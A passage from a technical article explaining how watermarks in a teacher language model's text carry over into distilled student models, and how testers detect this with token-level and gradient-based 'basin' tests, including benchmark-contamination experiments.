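The argument assumes an ideal hash function, so each distinct combination of window and token is independently green with probability γ. Condition 1 prevents the tester from counting the same combination several times, as with the repeated "Barack Obama" in ordinary text detection. Repetition is a bigger problem here because the tester scores hundreds of thousands of tokens.

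Condition 2 is specific to the student test. A combination in the teacher's text is more likely than chance to be green, because the teacher favored green tokens. If the student copies that combination, the tester counts the teacher's choice as the student's. This rarely matters in ordinary text detection, because the prompt that produced the text usually has no watermark.

In practice, Sander and colleagues applied a stricter version of condition 2. With an open model, they skipped every position whose window had already occurred in the text fed to the student. With a closed model, they skipped every window that occurred in the prompt. Their program records the combinations it has already processed in what they call a tape. Skipping these positions discards some usable evidence, but they accepted a weaker test to keep the p-values sound.

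The same reasoning applies to other watermarks that seed their random numbers from a window. For the Gumbel-max rule, the tester applies the usual gamma-distribution test to the student's predicted tokens. The watermark of Kuditipudi and colleagues has no formula for the p-value, so the tester would have to repeat the scoring with 10¹⁰ random keys to establish a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰. Each repetition would also take about a million times as much computation as scoring a green list. That watermark may well be radioactive, but Sander and colleagues judged that testing for it this way would take a prohibitive amount of computation.

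### How copying causes a false alarm

If the tester prompts a closed model with a watermarked instruction to repeat a sentence, any competent model will repeat the sentence, including its green tokens, whether or not it was trained on the teacher's output.

The student can also copy without being asked to, including in reading mode. Sander and colleagues give the example of a text that contains the sentence "The weather is nice" twice, with "nice" on the green list for "weather is". At the second "The weather is", the student will probably predict "nice" because language models readily continue a pattern they have just read, so this prediction is not evidence that the student was trained on watermarked text. The tester therefore scores only the first occurrence, where the student had nothing to copy.

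A small amount of copying from prompts can cause a false positive. If a student that was not trained on watermarked text copies 3% of its 600,000 scored tokens from prompts in which 48% of the tokens are green, those 18,000 tokens contain about 4,140 more green ones than expected by chance. With a standard deviation of 335, the excess is more than 12 standard deviations and the p-value is below 10⁻³⁰. Condition 1 does not prevent this, because the student copies different phrases from different prompts and each combination may occur only once.

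### Checks on clean models

To check the test, Sander and colleagues ran it on a student they had fine-tuned on unwatermarked instructions. Valid p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 in this case, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.29. The table gives the average p-values after about a million scored tokens. The right-hand column still counts each combination only once but leaves out the rule against copying.

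| Access to the clean student | Mean p-value with both rules | Mean p-value without the copying rule |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.46 | 0.053 |
| Closed | 0.42 | below 10⁻³⁰ |

Without the copying rule, the closed-model test would have wrongly flagged an innocent developer's model with apparent near-certainty. With both rules, the average p-values are close to 0.5 but slightly low. Sander and colleagues attribute this to remaining dependence between overlapping token sequences shorter than the scored combinations. It could also be chance, since the mean of even ten fully independent runs would be uncertain by about 0.09.

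To save computing time, the check used the same clean student for every run and varied only the keys, texts and watermark settings. A few dozen runs on one student can expose a gross error such as the one in the closed setting, but they can't confirm that a p-value as low as 10⁻⁵ occurs only once in 100,000 cases where the student is clean. The test relies on the mathematical argument for that error rate.

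Even a small error in a test's assumptions can produce a false detection when the sample is large. Sander and colleagues showed this with an older type of watermark that replaces words with synonyms and whose test assumes that each synonym has a fixed frequency in natural text. On unwatermarked text, the p-value was 0.76 for 10 lines, 2 × 10⁻⁷ for 500 lines and about 10⁻¹² for 1,000 lines.

Green lists can fail in this way too if the teacher applies them differently. WaterMax, for example, has the model write several ordinary drafts and keeps the one with the most green tokens. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) reports a reading-mode test that used about 100,000 tokens of WaterMax text on a model that had not trained on it. The p-value was 10⁻⁶, compared with 0.93 for text from an ordinary green-list sampler. Choosing whole drafts favours windows whose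 most natural next word is green, and a model that writes like the teacher will predict those same words even if it never trained on the teacher's text. The binomial formula therefore works only if the teacher applies its watermark one token at a time.

### What the p-value guarantees for a fixed key

The randomness in the argument comes from the choice of key, so the stated false-positive rate is an average over keys. A company that keeps one key makes that choice only once. If the key happens to make many common phrases green, models that were not trained on the teacher's output but write in similar ways will all tend to score high.

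*Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* reports tests of another kind of watermark, in which clean models were checked with 100 keys. Only two keys ever gave a false detection, but one of them flagged 18 of 30 clean models, because the clean models had nearly identical scores under a fixed key. Testing many clean models with the same key is therefore much less informative than running the same number of independent tests.

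For green lists, *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* gives the example of a key that raises the green share of text with no link to the watermark from 50% to 50.5%. Over 225,000 tokens, that shift alone would give a p-value of about 1 in a million. The shift is the same size, in percentage points, as the bias in the worked example above. De-duplication reduces the risk of a false positive because a common phrase then counts only once, but the test's guarantee still holds only on average over keys, not for each key.

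The same paper's remedy is to try 50 candidate keys on 100 unwatermarked texts of 800 characters and keep the key whose p-values are most evenly spread. This is sensible for ordinary text detection, but those texts contain only about 20,000 tokens in total, so a shift of half a percentage point is only 1.4 standard deviations. A tester who wants to rely on a bias that small should first run the full test, with the real key, on models known not to have been trained on the watermarked teacher's output.

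### Weighting by entropy

The filter either counts a token or ignores it. *TextSeal* (Sander et al., 2026) adds a finer adjustment by giving each prediction a weight that depends on its entropy.

Reading mode records only the student's most likely token, so it detects an inherited preference only where that preference changes which token ranks first. A slight preference can do this when two tokens are nearly tied. Positions where one token is far more likely than the rest add random variation to the score but almost no signal.

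Suppose half of the N predictions contain all of the signal. Dropping the other half leaves the excess unchanged but reduces the standard deviation from √N to √(N/2), in units of a single score's standard deviation. The excess is therefore 41% larger when measured in standard deviations, the same gain as from doubling the number of tokens. Ideally, each weight would be proportional to the signal expected at that position. The tester doesn't know the expected signal, but entropy is a reasonable stand-in.

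Sander and colleagues computed the entropy from the student's own probabilities, rescaled it and used its square root as the weight. A position with a rescaled entropy of 0.64 gets a weight of 0.8, and one with 0.04 gets 0.2. The weights don't depend on the key, so they don't systematically raise the total for a student that wasn't trained on watermarked text. They do change the total's distribution because its terms now differ in size, so Sander and colleagues computed the p-value from a gamma distribution with the same mean and variance as the weighted total. They checked a similar weighting in the text detector, though not in the test on students, and it gave no more false alarms than the nominal rate on a million unwatermarked Wikipedia passages.

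For ordinary text, the benefit of using entropy depends on how the detector uses it in the score. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* found that dropping tokens below an entropy threshold helped in only some configurations, and never by more than 20%. The *TextSeal* detector's median p-value improved from about 10⁻⁴·⁸ to 10⁻⁶·² with continuous weights and a small auxiliary model to estimate the entropy.

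Sander and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on a larger model's watermarked solutions to mathematics problems. They then ran the training texts through the student in reading mode, with the same de-duplication rules as before, and compared eight weighting functions. Equal weights gave a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁸⁴, and the square-root weights gave 4 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. Weights proportional to the raw entropy were no better than equal weights, so adjusting too strongly for entropy can remove the benefit. *TextSeal* elsewhere lists a p-value of about 10⁻³⁶ for a student tested with square-root weights, so the ranking of the weighting functions is safer to rely on than the exact figures.

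## How much of the watermark reaches the student

A p-value depends on both the student's bias and how much text the tester scored, so p-values from different experiments don't directly show how much of the watermark each student inherited. For several of the experiments below, the published numbers are enough to calculate the bias from the p-value.

### The share of watermarked training data

In 2024, Sander and colleagues were the first to show that a student can inherit a watermark by accident, from training data that mostly lacks it. They built six training sets of about 14 million tokens each from question-answer pairs written by Llama-2-chat-7B. The watermarked share of the pairs was 0, 1, 5, 10, 50 or 100%. They fine-tuned Llama-1-7B on each set for three epochs, or passes through the data. They chose Llama-1 because Meta had trained it on different data from Llama-2, so that a shared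 base model could not bias the results.

The table gives typical p-values for the four settings, with "stored" for supervised detection and "new" for unsupervised detection.

| Access to the student | Teacher texts | Watermarked share | Typical p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Stored | 1% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Closed | Stored | 1% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Open | New | 5% | below 10⁻⁵ |
| Open | New | 10% | 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁵ |
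| Closed | New | 10% | about 10⁻⁵ |

With the stored texts, 1% of the training data, or about 1,000 pairs, was enough to detect the watermark. When the tester uses these texts on an open model, every window scored appeared in training in the same context. A closed model answering its own training questions also tends to reproduce the watermarked answers it learned.

For a closed model tested with new texts, a share of 10% was barely enough, and some of the ten runs gave much weaker results than the average. The closed-model test also takes many queries. The main experiment used about 10,000, though Fernandez (2025) estimates in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* that a confident result needs about 1,000. This weakness led to newer closed-model detectors, such as the one in *Watermark Basins*.

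Sander and colleagues also tested cases between the two extremes, using an open model and a watermarked share of 5%. They varied how much of the tester's stored text the student had trained on. At 0.1%, the typical p-value was 10⁻⁵·⁸, about the same as with new texts. It was 10⁻⁶·⁵ at 1%, 10⁻¹⁶ at 5%, and below 10⁻³⁰ at 10%. So a customer who collects a large number of answers and trains on only a tenth of them is still very easy to detect if the teacher's owner kept a record.

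### The size of the bias

In these experiments, 25% of an open student's predictions would be green by chance. A student with a 10% watermarked share had a p-value of 10⁻¹⁵ on 225,000 predictions, which corresponds to about 25.7% green, an excess of roughly 0.7 percentage points. With a 5% share, the excess was about 0.4 points.

When all the training data was watermarked, testing 10,000 of the student's predictions gave a typical p-value of 10⁻³². This corresponds to about 30% green tokens, 5 points above the 25% expected without a watermark. The teacher's own text was about 48% green, 23 points above that baseline. On new text, the student therefore showed less than a quarter of the teacher's bias. This comparison is rough because the student's figure is based on its most likely token at each position, while the teacher's is based on randomly sampled tokens.

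The excess is very roughly proportional to the watermarked share. The number of tokens a test needs grows with one over the square of the excess, so halving the share means scoring about four times as much text. But Sander and colleagues found that the p-values level off after a certain number of tokens, so a tester can't always make up for a tiny share by scoring more text.

Sander and colleagues trained only one student for each share and tested it on different text in each of the ten runs behind an average, so the spread between runs doesn't include variation between students. The "typical p-value" is an average of the logarithms of ten p-values and is not itself a p-value. Sander and colleagues warn against treating 5% as a universal threshold, because the figure depends on the watermark and the fine-tuning method. They are more confident in comparisons, such as the advantage of open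 over closed access.

The strength of the watermark's trace also depends on the rest of the training data. In the main experiment, the unwatermarked pairs were also machine-generated. When Sander and colleagues replaced them with human-written conversations and kept the watermarked share at 10%, the typical p-value fell from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻³². They suspect that the human text shares fewer token sequences with the watermarked text. Unwatermarked machine text contains many of the same windows, followed by tokens the teacher chose without the watermark, which probably weakens the preferences the student is learning. If this holds more generally, the main experiment underestimates the trace in a student whose developer adds some teacher output to human data.

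The watermark had little effect on the student's abilities, so a developer who looked only at test scores would have no reason to suspect one. Across four tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, Sander and colleagues report an average score between 15.5 and 15.9 for each share of watermarked data, compared with 15.7 before fine-tuning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the student scored 33.6% without watermarked data, 35.0% with half and 31.0% with all of it.

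A student can also inherit a message hidden in the watermark. Sander and colleagues tested this with a watermark that encodes a string of bits in the text. The key and the window select a position in the message and divide the vocabulary into four parts, and the sampler favours the part matching the two bits at that position. To read the message from the student, the tester counts which part the student favours for each position. They tried messages of 8, 16 and 32 bits with closed access and stored texts. The tester recovered a larger fraction of the bits correctly when the watermarked share was larger and when the message was shorter. A company could use such a message to identify which customer account or model version had produced the training data.

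### How the developer trains the student

Sander and colleagues next varied the fine-tuning settings. All the training data in these runs was watermarked, and the tester scored 10,000 predictions by an open model on new teacher texts. In the standard run, they fine-tuned all the weights of a 7B model for three epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.

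| Change from the standard run | Typical p-value |
|---|---|
| None | 10⁻³² |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| Learning rate 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵⁸ |
| One epoch | 10⁻²¹ |
| Two epochs | 10⁻²⁹ |
| Four epochs | 10⁻³⁵ |
| Q-LoRA adapter instead of full fine-tuning | 10⁻¹¹ |
| 13B student | 10⁻³³ |
| 13B teacher | 10⁻³¹ |

Sander and colleagues conclude that the watermark leaves a stronger trace when the student fits its training data more closely. Most of the trace was present after one epoch, and the fourth added little. Model size hardly mattered, and using the largest Llama-2 chat model as the teacher also gave a p-value of about 10⁻³².

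Large differences in p-value can correspond to small differences in bias. Raising the learning rate tenfold changed the p-value by 26 orders of magnitude, but the share of green predictions rose from about 30% to 32%. With Q-LoRA, the share was about 28%. A tester would need roughly three times as many tokens to get the same p-value for the Q-LoRA student as for the fully fine-tuned one. Many developers use adapters, so testers may well face this handicap, but it isn't severe.

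### Why longer windows leave a weaker trace

The length of the watermark window had a much larger effect. Sander and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B the beginnings of English Wikipedia articles and had it write watermarked continuations. They fine-tuned Llama-1-7B on these for 1,000 steps, or about 16 million tokens, with no unwatermarked continuations mixed in, and then scored 30,000 tokens of the student's output. The table compares the typical p-value for 100 tokens of the training text with the p-value for the student.

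| Window | Green list, training text | Green list, student | Gumbel-max, training text | Gumbel-max, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 10⁻⁸·⁶ | 10⁻⁴³·⁷ | 10⁻⁷·⁷ | 10⁻⁴⁷·² |
| k = 2 | 10⁻⁶·⁴ | 10⁻¹⁰·² | 10⁻⁷·⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸·⁴ |
| k = 4 | 10⁻⁶·⁷ | 10⁻¹·⁴ | 10⁻⁷·¹ | 10⁻²·⁸ |

The watermark was about equally easy to detect in the training text at every window length. In the student, it was extremely easy to detect with a window of one token but barely detectable with a window of four.

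The number of possible windows explains much of this. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000 one-token windows but about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token windows. In 16 million tokens of training text, a one-token window occurs more than 300 times on average, but the text can contain at most 0.7% of the two-token windows and one in several hundred billion of the four-token windows. Even with common phrases, the overlap between training text and test text shrinks quickly as the window gets longer.

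Having fewer possible windows helps the tester in two ways. The student sees each combination of window and next token more often during training, so it learns the preference better. It has also learned something about more of the windows that appear in its later output. Gu and colleagues found the same pattern when they deliberately taught students a watermark.

Detection is still possible with a long window, but it takes more text. For the green list with k = 4, the student's score was about 1.8 standard deviations above chance, compared with about 6.4 for k = 2. If the bias stayed the same over more text, the tester could reach 6.4 standard deviations with k = 4 by scoring about 400,000 tokens instead of 30,000. This student was trained only on watermarked continuations, and the tester would need even more text if they made up a smaller share of the training data.

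The choice of window therefore affects how likely the owner is to detect a distilled model. Aaronson's prototype used a window of four tokens, which left the weakest trace in this experiment. A company that wanted strong radioactivity would choose a shorter window, but the watermark's preferences would then recur more often in its published text.

### When the tester doesn't know the language

Sander and colleagues also tested a case in which the tester doesn't know the language of the training data. They prompted a student trained on watermarked English text with the beginnings of Wikipedia articles in English and four other languages, and scored 250,000 tokens in each. The p-value was below 10⁻⁵⁰ in English. In the other languages it was 10⁻⁷·⁸, 10⁻⁵·⁷, 10⁻⁴·⁰ and 10⁻²·¹.

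English training probably left a trace in other languages because the languages share some token sequences, such as names, numbers, punctuation and pieces of words. Sander and colleagues attribute the weaker results in those languages to the small number of shared sequences.

Combining all five results with Fisher's method gives a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰. Without English, the other four combine to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, much smaller than any of them alone. A tester who tried those four languages but not English, the correct one, would still have had strong evidence that this student was trained on watermarked text.

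Fisher's method weakens the evidence when only one of the tests contains a signal. If one language gives a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰ and four others give 0.5, the combined p-value is about 10⁻⁷. That is still convincing, but a weaker signal could be missed when combined with many tests that contain none. The method also assumes that the tests are independent. If the same phrases appear in several languages, the tester should count each combination of window and token in only one language.

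### Watermarked reasoning traces

The students described so far learned from short answers or encyclopedia text. Developers now often distil reasoning traces, the long step-by-step solutions that a model writes before its final answer. In *TextSeal*, Sander and colleagues tested whether watermarks survive this distillation. The teacher was the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and the student was Qwen2.5-3B.

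The experiment used 5,000 mathematics problems that the student could not yet solve. The teacher answered each problem four times, once each with the Gumbel-max rule, TextSeal's two-key variant of it, SynthID-Text and no watermark. All three watermarks are distortion-free in the single-token sense and used a window of three tokens. A filter then removed solutions that were unfinished, repetitive or wrong. The student trained on the remaining solutions for three epochs with a LoRA adapter.

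The filter removed the most traces from the Gumbel-max teacher, because the teacher's deterministic choices often led to repetitive loops. To check whether the amount of data explained the results, Sander and colleagues trained two more sets of students, one with 1,991 traces for each method and the other with about 15.1 million characters for each. The table shows the students' accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The untrained student scored 64.5%.

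| Teacher's watermark | Traces kept | Accuracy, all traces | Accuracy, equal traces | Accuracy, equal text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 1,991 | 78.8% | 77.7% | 78.6% |
| TextSeal | 2,352 | 79.9% | 81.0% | 79.7% |
| SynthID-Text | 2,408 | 75.2% | 78.8% | 79.6% |
| None | 2,400 | 75.5% | 78.8% | 77.6% |

Every student gained more than 10 percentage points, and the watermarks did no visible harm. The table doesn't support a ranking of the schemes by accuracy, because differences of a few points are probably variation between training runs. The Gumbel-max students trained on the same 1,991 traces in all three columns, yet their scores differ by about a point. The student without a watermark scored 3 points higher when trained on fewer traces than when trained on all of them.

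All three watermarks were clearly detectable in the students. With all the traces, *TextSeal* reports p-values of about 10⁻³⁶ for its own watermark, 10⁻²⁵ for Gumbel-max and 10⁻¹⁴ for SynthID-Text. This comparison favours TextSeal because its student trained on more text than the Gumbel-max student and only its score used entropy weights. With equal amounts of data, Gumbel-max gave the strongest signal. This is to be expected, because TextSeal uses a second key for about a tenth of the tokens, which divides its preferences between two keys.

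All these tests, including the comparison of entropy weights that gave a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰, were run under conditions that favored detection. The tester had open access to the student and scored its predictions on the traces it had trained on, all of which carried the watermark. The experiment did not cover a competitor's closed model tested without its training data, which could give a far weaker result.

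The bias behind these p-values is also very small. After de-duplication, the tests scored between 1.4 and 2.2 million predictions per student. With that many, an average score less than 1% above chance gives the Gumbel-max student a p-value of 10⁻²⁵, and an average 1 to 2% above chance gives 10⁻¹¹⁰. By comparison, the teacher's score is 50% above chance when two tokens are equally likely. Many steps in a mathematical solution allow only one token, which leaves less room for the watermark, and the LoRA adapter and the longer window probably reduced the trace further.

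### Watermarked benchmarks in pretraining

All these students acquired the watermark in fine-tuning. A model can also acquire it in pretraining, where the watermarked text is a tiny part of the corpus. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, because a model's score on a public benchmark no longer measures its ability if the questions end up in its training data.

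Their remedy is for the benchmark's publisher to watermark the questions before releasing them. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rephrase questions from ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, two sets of school science questions, and a sample of 5,000 questions from MMLU. The watermark used a green list containing half the vocabulary, a bias of up to δ = 4 and a window of two tokens. Existing Llama models scored about the same on the rephrased ARC-Easy questions as on the originals, and ranked in the same order, even when 80% of the tokens were green.

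They then trained models with a billion weights from scratch on 10 billion tokens of web text, in 10,000 steps of about a million tokens each. In the middle of training, they replaced 0, 4, 8 or 16 of the steps with batches of the three benchmarks. Afterwards they ran the reading-mode test on the benchmark questions. They also measured how much the contamination raised the model's scores, using different wording around the questions than in training.

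| Contaminated steps | ARC-Easy (112,000 tokens) | ARC-Challenge (64,000 tokens) | MMLU sample (325,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.13 |
| 4 | +4.3 points, p = 10⁻³ | +3.1 points, p = 0.06 | +5.1 points, p = 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 8 | +9.5 points, p = 3 × 10⁻⁶ | +9.9 points, p = 3 × 10⁻⁵ | +10.2 points, p < 10⁻¹² |
| 16 | +18.2 points, p < 10⁻¹² | +24.9 points, p < 10⁻¹² | +23.5 points, p < 10⁻¹² |

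Four steps are 0.04% of the training, much less than the smallest watermarked share in the fine-tuning experiments. Detection was possible because the tester had the exact questions and the model had seen them several times.

The gain in score and the evidence of contamination grow together because a model that memorises the questions gets better at answering them and also predicts more of their green tokens. Tests on smaller models confirm this. To gain about 6 points on the MMLU sample, the billion-weight model needed four contaminated steps, a model with 360 million weights needed eight, and one with 135 million needed sixteen. The p-value was around 10⁻⁵ in all three cases. So on a given benchmark, the p-value followed the size of the unfair gain, not the number of contaminated steps.

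However, readers can't convert the p-value into a gain without knowing the size of the benchmark. A gain of about 10 points gave a p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁵ on the smallest benchmark and less than 10⁻¹² on the largest, which has five times as many tokens to score. The p-value is the probability that a clean model would score this high, not an upper bound on the probability that the model is clean, as Sander and colleagues describe it.

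Here the effect of window length was reversed. On ARC-Easy with sixteen contaminated steps, the p-value was 10⁻⁶ with no window, 10⁻²⁶ with a one-token window and 10⁻³⁹ with a two-token window. The bias was equally strong in each case, with 53% of predictions green. The p-values differed because of de-duplication. A benchmark is short, and with shorter windows more of its predictions repeat a combination that the tester has already counted. That left 5,000 predictions to score with no window, 28,000 with one token and 47,000 with two. The tester also fed the model the exact training text, so all the scored windows had occurred in training, whatever their length. Shorter windows therefore help mainly when the tester has plenty of text but not the text the student trained on.

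*STAMP Your Content* (2025) compared the radioactivity test with a rival test that also uses watermarked rephrasings, and found that the radioactivity test missed a low level of contamination. The researchers inserted benchmark questions four times each into a training corpus of 2 billion tokens, with a weaker bias of δ = 2. The radioactivity test gave p-values of 0.61 and 0.13 on two benchmarks, while the rival test detected the contamination. This fits the results above, where four contaminated steps were not enough for a clear result on ARC-Challenge even with δ = 4. The paper also points out that the radioactivity test needs the rephrasing model and the suspect model to split text into the same tokens. Sander and colleagues used a shared tokenizer throughout. When the tokenizers differ, they suggest scoring only the tokens that both vocabularies contain, which leaves fewer predictions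 to score, especially with longer windows.

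## Where the signal sits in the student and what weakens it

A tester can infer from a green share of 25.7% instead of 25% that a student has inherited a watermark, but not how the student's weights store it. They could store many separate preferences, each slightly favoring certain tokens after one particular window. Or training on watermarked text could shift the weights in a common direction that depends on the key, in which case a tester could look for that overall shift instead of checking individual windows.

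In 2024, Sander and colleagues described the watermark's trace in the student as separate memories of windows seen in training. They found weaker traces with longer windows and in other languages, which fits this account because in both cases fewer of the scored windows had occurred in training.

If the trace is a collection of memories, later training should erase only the ones whose windows it revisits. If the trace is a common direction in the weights, later training should leave all of it intact unless the weights happen to move back along that direction.

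The two accounts overlap, because memorization changes the weights, and every change has a direction. It is still unknown whether two students trained on different texts watermarked with the same key change in the same direction. The key can shift both students in a common direction only through windows that appear in both texts, because the hash function makes the key's random numbers for different windows independent.

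Measuring a direction might reveal more than counting tokens. A student that has learned to write "nice" after "weather is" may also write it slightly more often after "weather was", because the network treats similar contexts similarly. This spillover might help a test that compares directions, but not the token test, which scores "weather was" with its own, unrelated random numbers.

### Subtracting the clean student

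In *Watermark Basins* (October 2026), Hongyan Chang, Hady Elsahar and colleagues at Meta argued for a common direction. They fine-tuned two copies of the same base model on solutions to the same problems, with the same settings, using the teacher's watermarked solutions for one copy and unwatermarked solutions for the other.

Let u be the change in the watermarked student's weights and c the change in the clean student's weights. Both include what the students learned about mathematics, so the researchers subtracted the part of u that points along c:

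w = u − (u·c / c·c) c.

Consider a model with only two weights. If clean training changed them by (10, 0) and watermarked training changed them by (9, 1), w would be (0, 1). The direction of w is the watermark axis, and the direction of c is the task axis.

They then shifted the watermarked student's weights by various amounts along the two axes and ran the open-model token test at each point. The watermark stayed detectable over a long stretch of the task axis, but a few small steps along the watermark axis reduced the test score to its floor. They named this long, narrow region the watermark basin and proposed that training on text made with a given key moves any student into a region specific to that key.

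The map, which comes from one student and one key, is limited evidence for this. Moving back along the watermark axis undoes the part of the training that the clean student did not share, so the signal has to disappear somewhere on the way. The two students were also trained on differently worded solutions, because a watermark changes which tokens the teacher picks. Two clean students trained on separate samples of unwatermarked solutions would differ too, so part of w probably has nothing to do with the key. One student also can't show whether others with the same key moved in the same direction. The researchers' detector, built on this idea, gives better evidence on that point.

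### How the basin test works

A tester with closed-model access can't see the suspect's weights, so Chang and colleagues measure how the suspect's text would change a model the tester controls, which they call the probe. For any question and answer, the tester can calculate the gradient of the answer's log-probability, which is the direction to nudge the probe's weights to make that answer more likely. If a student has inherited a key, its answers should push the probe partly in the same direction as the teacher's answers under that key.

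The probe was Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion weights. The researchers added an adapter, trained it briefly on about 450 unwatermarked solutions by the teacher, and then froze it. They computed gradients only for the adapter's weights. With a three-token window and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test flagged 89% of the students with the trained adapter, 33% with an untrained adapter and 6% with no adapter.

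The test has four steps:

1. The teacher answers 512 questions under the real key and again under each of 999 decoy keys. For each key, the tester averages the gradients of the answers into one reference gradient.
2. The suspect answers about 1,900 other questions, and the tester averages the gradients of these answers in the same way.
3. The tester removes from every gradient the directions that ordinary models have in common.
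4. The tester computes the cosine similarity between what remains of the suspect's gradient and each of the 1,000 reference gradients, and ranks the real key among the decoys.

Step 3 is necessary because all the answers are worked solutions to mathematics problems, and their gradients are so alike that every key seems to match the suspect. To find the directions these gradients share, the researchers had 43 public models answer questions at three temperatures each. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, and removed the top 100. With a one-token window and a 5% threshold, this raised the share of students flagged from 70% to 92%. It also reduced false positives for particular keys, since before the removal one key in twenty flagged roughly 40% or more of the clean models.

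If m decoys score at least as high as the real key, the p-value is (1 + m)/1,000. This method, like the ranking test of Kuditipudi and colleagues, doesn't require a formula for the score distribution.

The p-value here can't fall below 0.001, whereas the token test can give values such as 10⁻³⁰. Each reference gradient took about 27 minutes on one GPU, so the full set took around 450 GPU-hours. Reaching a p-value of one in a million would take a million keys and about 450,000 GPU-hours.

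As with the token test, the false-positive rate is an average over keys. Chang and colleagues treated each of the 1,000 keys as the real one and tested it on the clean models at the 5% threshold. The test wrongly flagged 4.3% of these models with the median key, but about a quarter with the worst. With so few models, some spread between keys is unavoidable, but chance alone would rarely push the worst key above 13.5%. An owner would therefore have to check the false-positive rate of the key in use.

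The basin test does not use the watermark's scoring rule, so it works with any keyed watermark. But it needs reference gradients, which only someone who can run the teacher under other keys can produce.

### Results across 24 architectures

For the main comparison, the teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with TextSeal's two-key watermark. The students spanned 24 architectures from six model families and had between 135 million and 8.2 billion weights. The researchers trained 50 students of each architecture for each window length, or 1,200 students per window length. Each student learned from 1,900 correct solutions, all watermarked. The researchers then ran both tests on the same text, about a million tokens of each student's answers to new problems. The table gives the share of students flagged at three false-positive rates.

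| Window | Basin test, 5% | Basin test, 1% | Basin test, 0.1% | Token test, 5% | Token test, 1% | Token test, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 92% | 86% | 79% | 71% | 52% | 29% |
| k = 2 | 86% | 78% | 66% | 52% | 29% | 12% |
| k = 3 | 80% | 65% | 45% | 20% | 7% | 1% |

The reference gradients came from questions that the students had neither trained on nor answered in the test. So different texts made with one key push a model in a partly shared direction, and this holds for many students and many keys. But the basin test also weakens as the window gets longer, as one would expect if the shared direction comes from shared windows, which become rarer as the window grows.

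The basin test improved steadily as the researchers added more of a student's answers, but the token test was strongest at roughly 500,000 tokens and then declined. De-duplication probably explains the decline. The common windows, where the student's preferences are strongest, appear early and count only once per token, so later text adds mostly rare windows that contribute noise.

The token test in the table weights all tokens equally. When Chang and colleagues weighted tokens by entropy instead, the test's detection rate at the 5% threshold rose by 8 to 30 percentage points, depending on the watermark and the window. For TextSeal with k = 1, the rate at the 0.1% threshold rose from 28% to 60%. The basin test still had a higher detection rate, but its lead over the best available token test is smaller than the table shows. With k = 3, however, the weighting made no difference at the strictest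 threshold, where the token test still flagged only 2%.

The researchers also varied the teacher, its temperature and its watermark, using Qwen2.5-3B students. At a temperature of 0.5, the teacher's text is more predictable, so there are fewer choices for the watermark to influence. With k = 1, the basin test still flagged 99% of the students at the 0.1% threshold, while the token test flagged 2%. With k = 3, the basin test flagged 22%, down from 88% at a temperature of 1.

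For the other watermarks, the basin test with k = 3 and the same threshold flagged all the Gumbel-max students, 78% of the SynthID-Text students and 34% of the green-list students. For other teachers, it flagged from 30% of students for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 100% for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Where the basin test fails

In the main comparison, all the training data was watermarked. Chang and colleagues also trained students on 1,900 solutions, only some of which were watermarked. With k = 3 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the basin test did no better than chance when the watermarked share was 10% or less. It flagged more than 90% of the students once the share reached 75%. The test is therefore unlikely to help with accidental distillation, where a small amount of teacher output ends up in a large dataset.

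Detection also depends on the rank of the student's LoRA adapter. With the default rank of 512, the test flagged all the students at the 1% threshold, but with rank 16 it flagged only 16% of them. The number of epochs mattered less, since the test flagged 78% of the students after a single pass through the data.

Detection also depended heavily on the subject of the test questions. The researchers tested 100 students trained on OpenR1-Math, a collection of mathematics problems, with other kinds of questions, and rebuilt both detectors for each kind. The table gives the share flagged at a 1% false-positive rate with k = 1.

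| Questions put to the student | Basin test | Token test |
|---|---|---|
| New problems from OpenR1-Math | 100% | 49% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 74% | 49% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 14% | 13% |
| Programming | 5% | 19% |
| General chat | 1% | 4% |

The basin test lost most of its power even on school mathematics, and the token test outperformed it on programming. Separate memories explain this pattern more easily than a shift during training into a region that affects everything the student writes, because the signal from such a shift should not fade so quickly when the subject changes. Preferences learned for the phrases of long mathematical solutions have little chance to appear in a Python program.

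The main practical lesson is that a negative result means little unless the tester has guessed the subject of the training data.

The student's architecture also affects detection. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, was the clearest exception. With k = 1 and a 0.1% false-positive rate, the token test flagged 88% of the Gemma-2-2B students, while the basin test flagged only 7%. The watermark was therefore present in these students and their text, but the basin test rarely detected it.

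Chang and colleagues conclude that most of the students the basin test misses never learned the task, so a developer could escape detection only by giving up the ability that made distillation worthwhile. The Gemma-2-2B students fit this conclusion, since they solved only about 11% of the GSM8K problems. The Qwen3-8B-Base students are an exception, because they solved 87% with k = 3 but the test flagged only 24% of these students at the 0.1% threshold. It flagged 92% of the students that started from the instruction-tuned version of the same model, although they were only about three points more accurate. Failing at the task also didn't always prevent detection. With k = 1, the test flagged 56% of the Llama-Guard-3-1B students, although they solved less than 4% of the problems.

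### Why the token test looks weaker than in 2024

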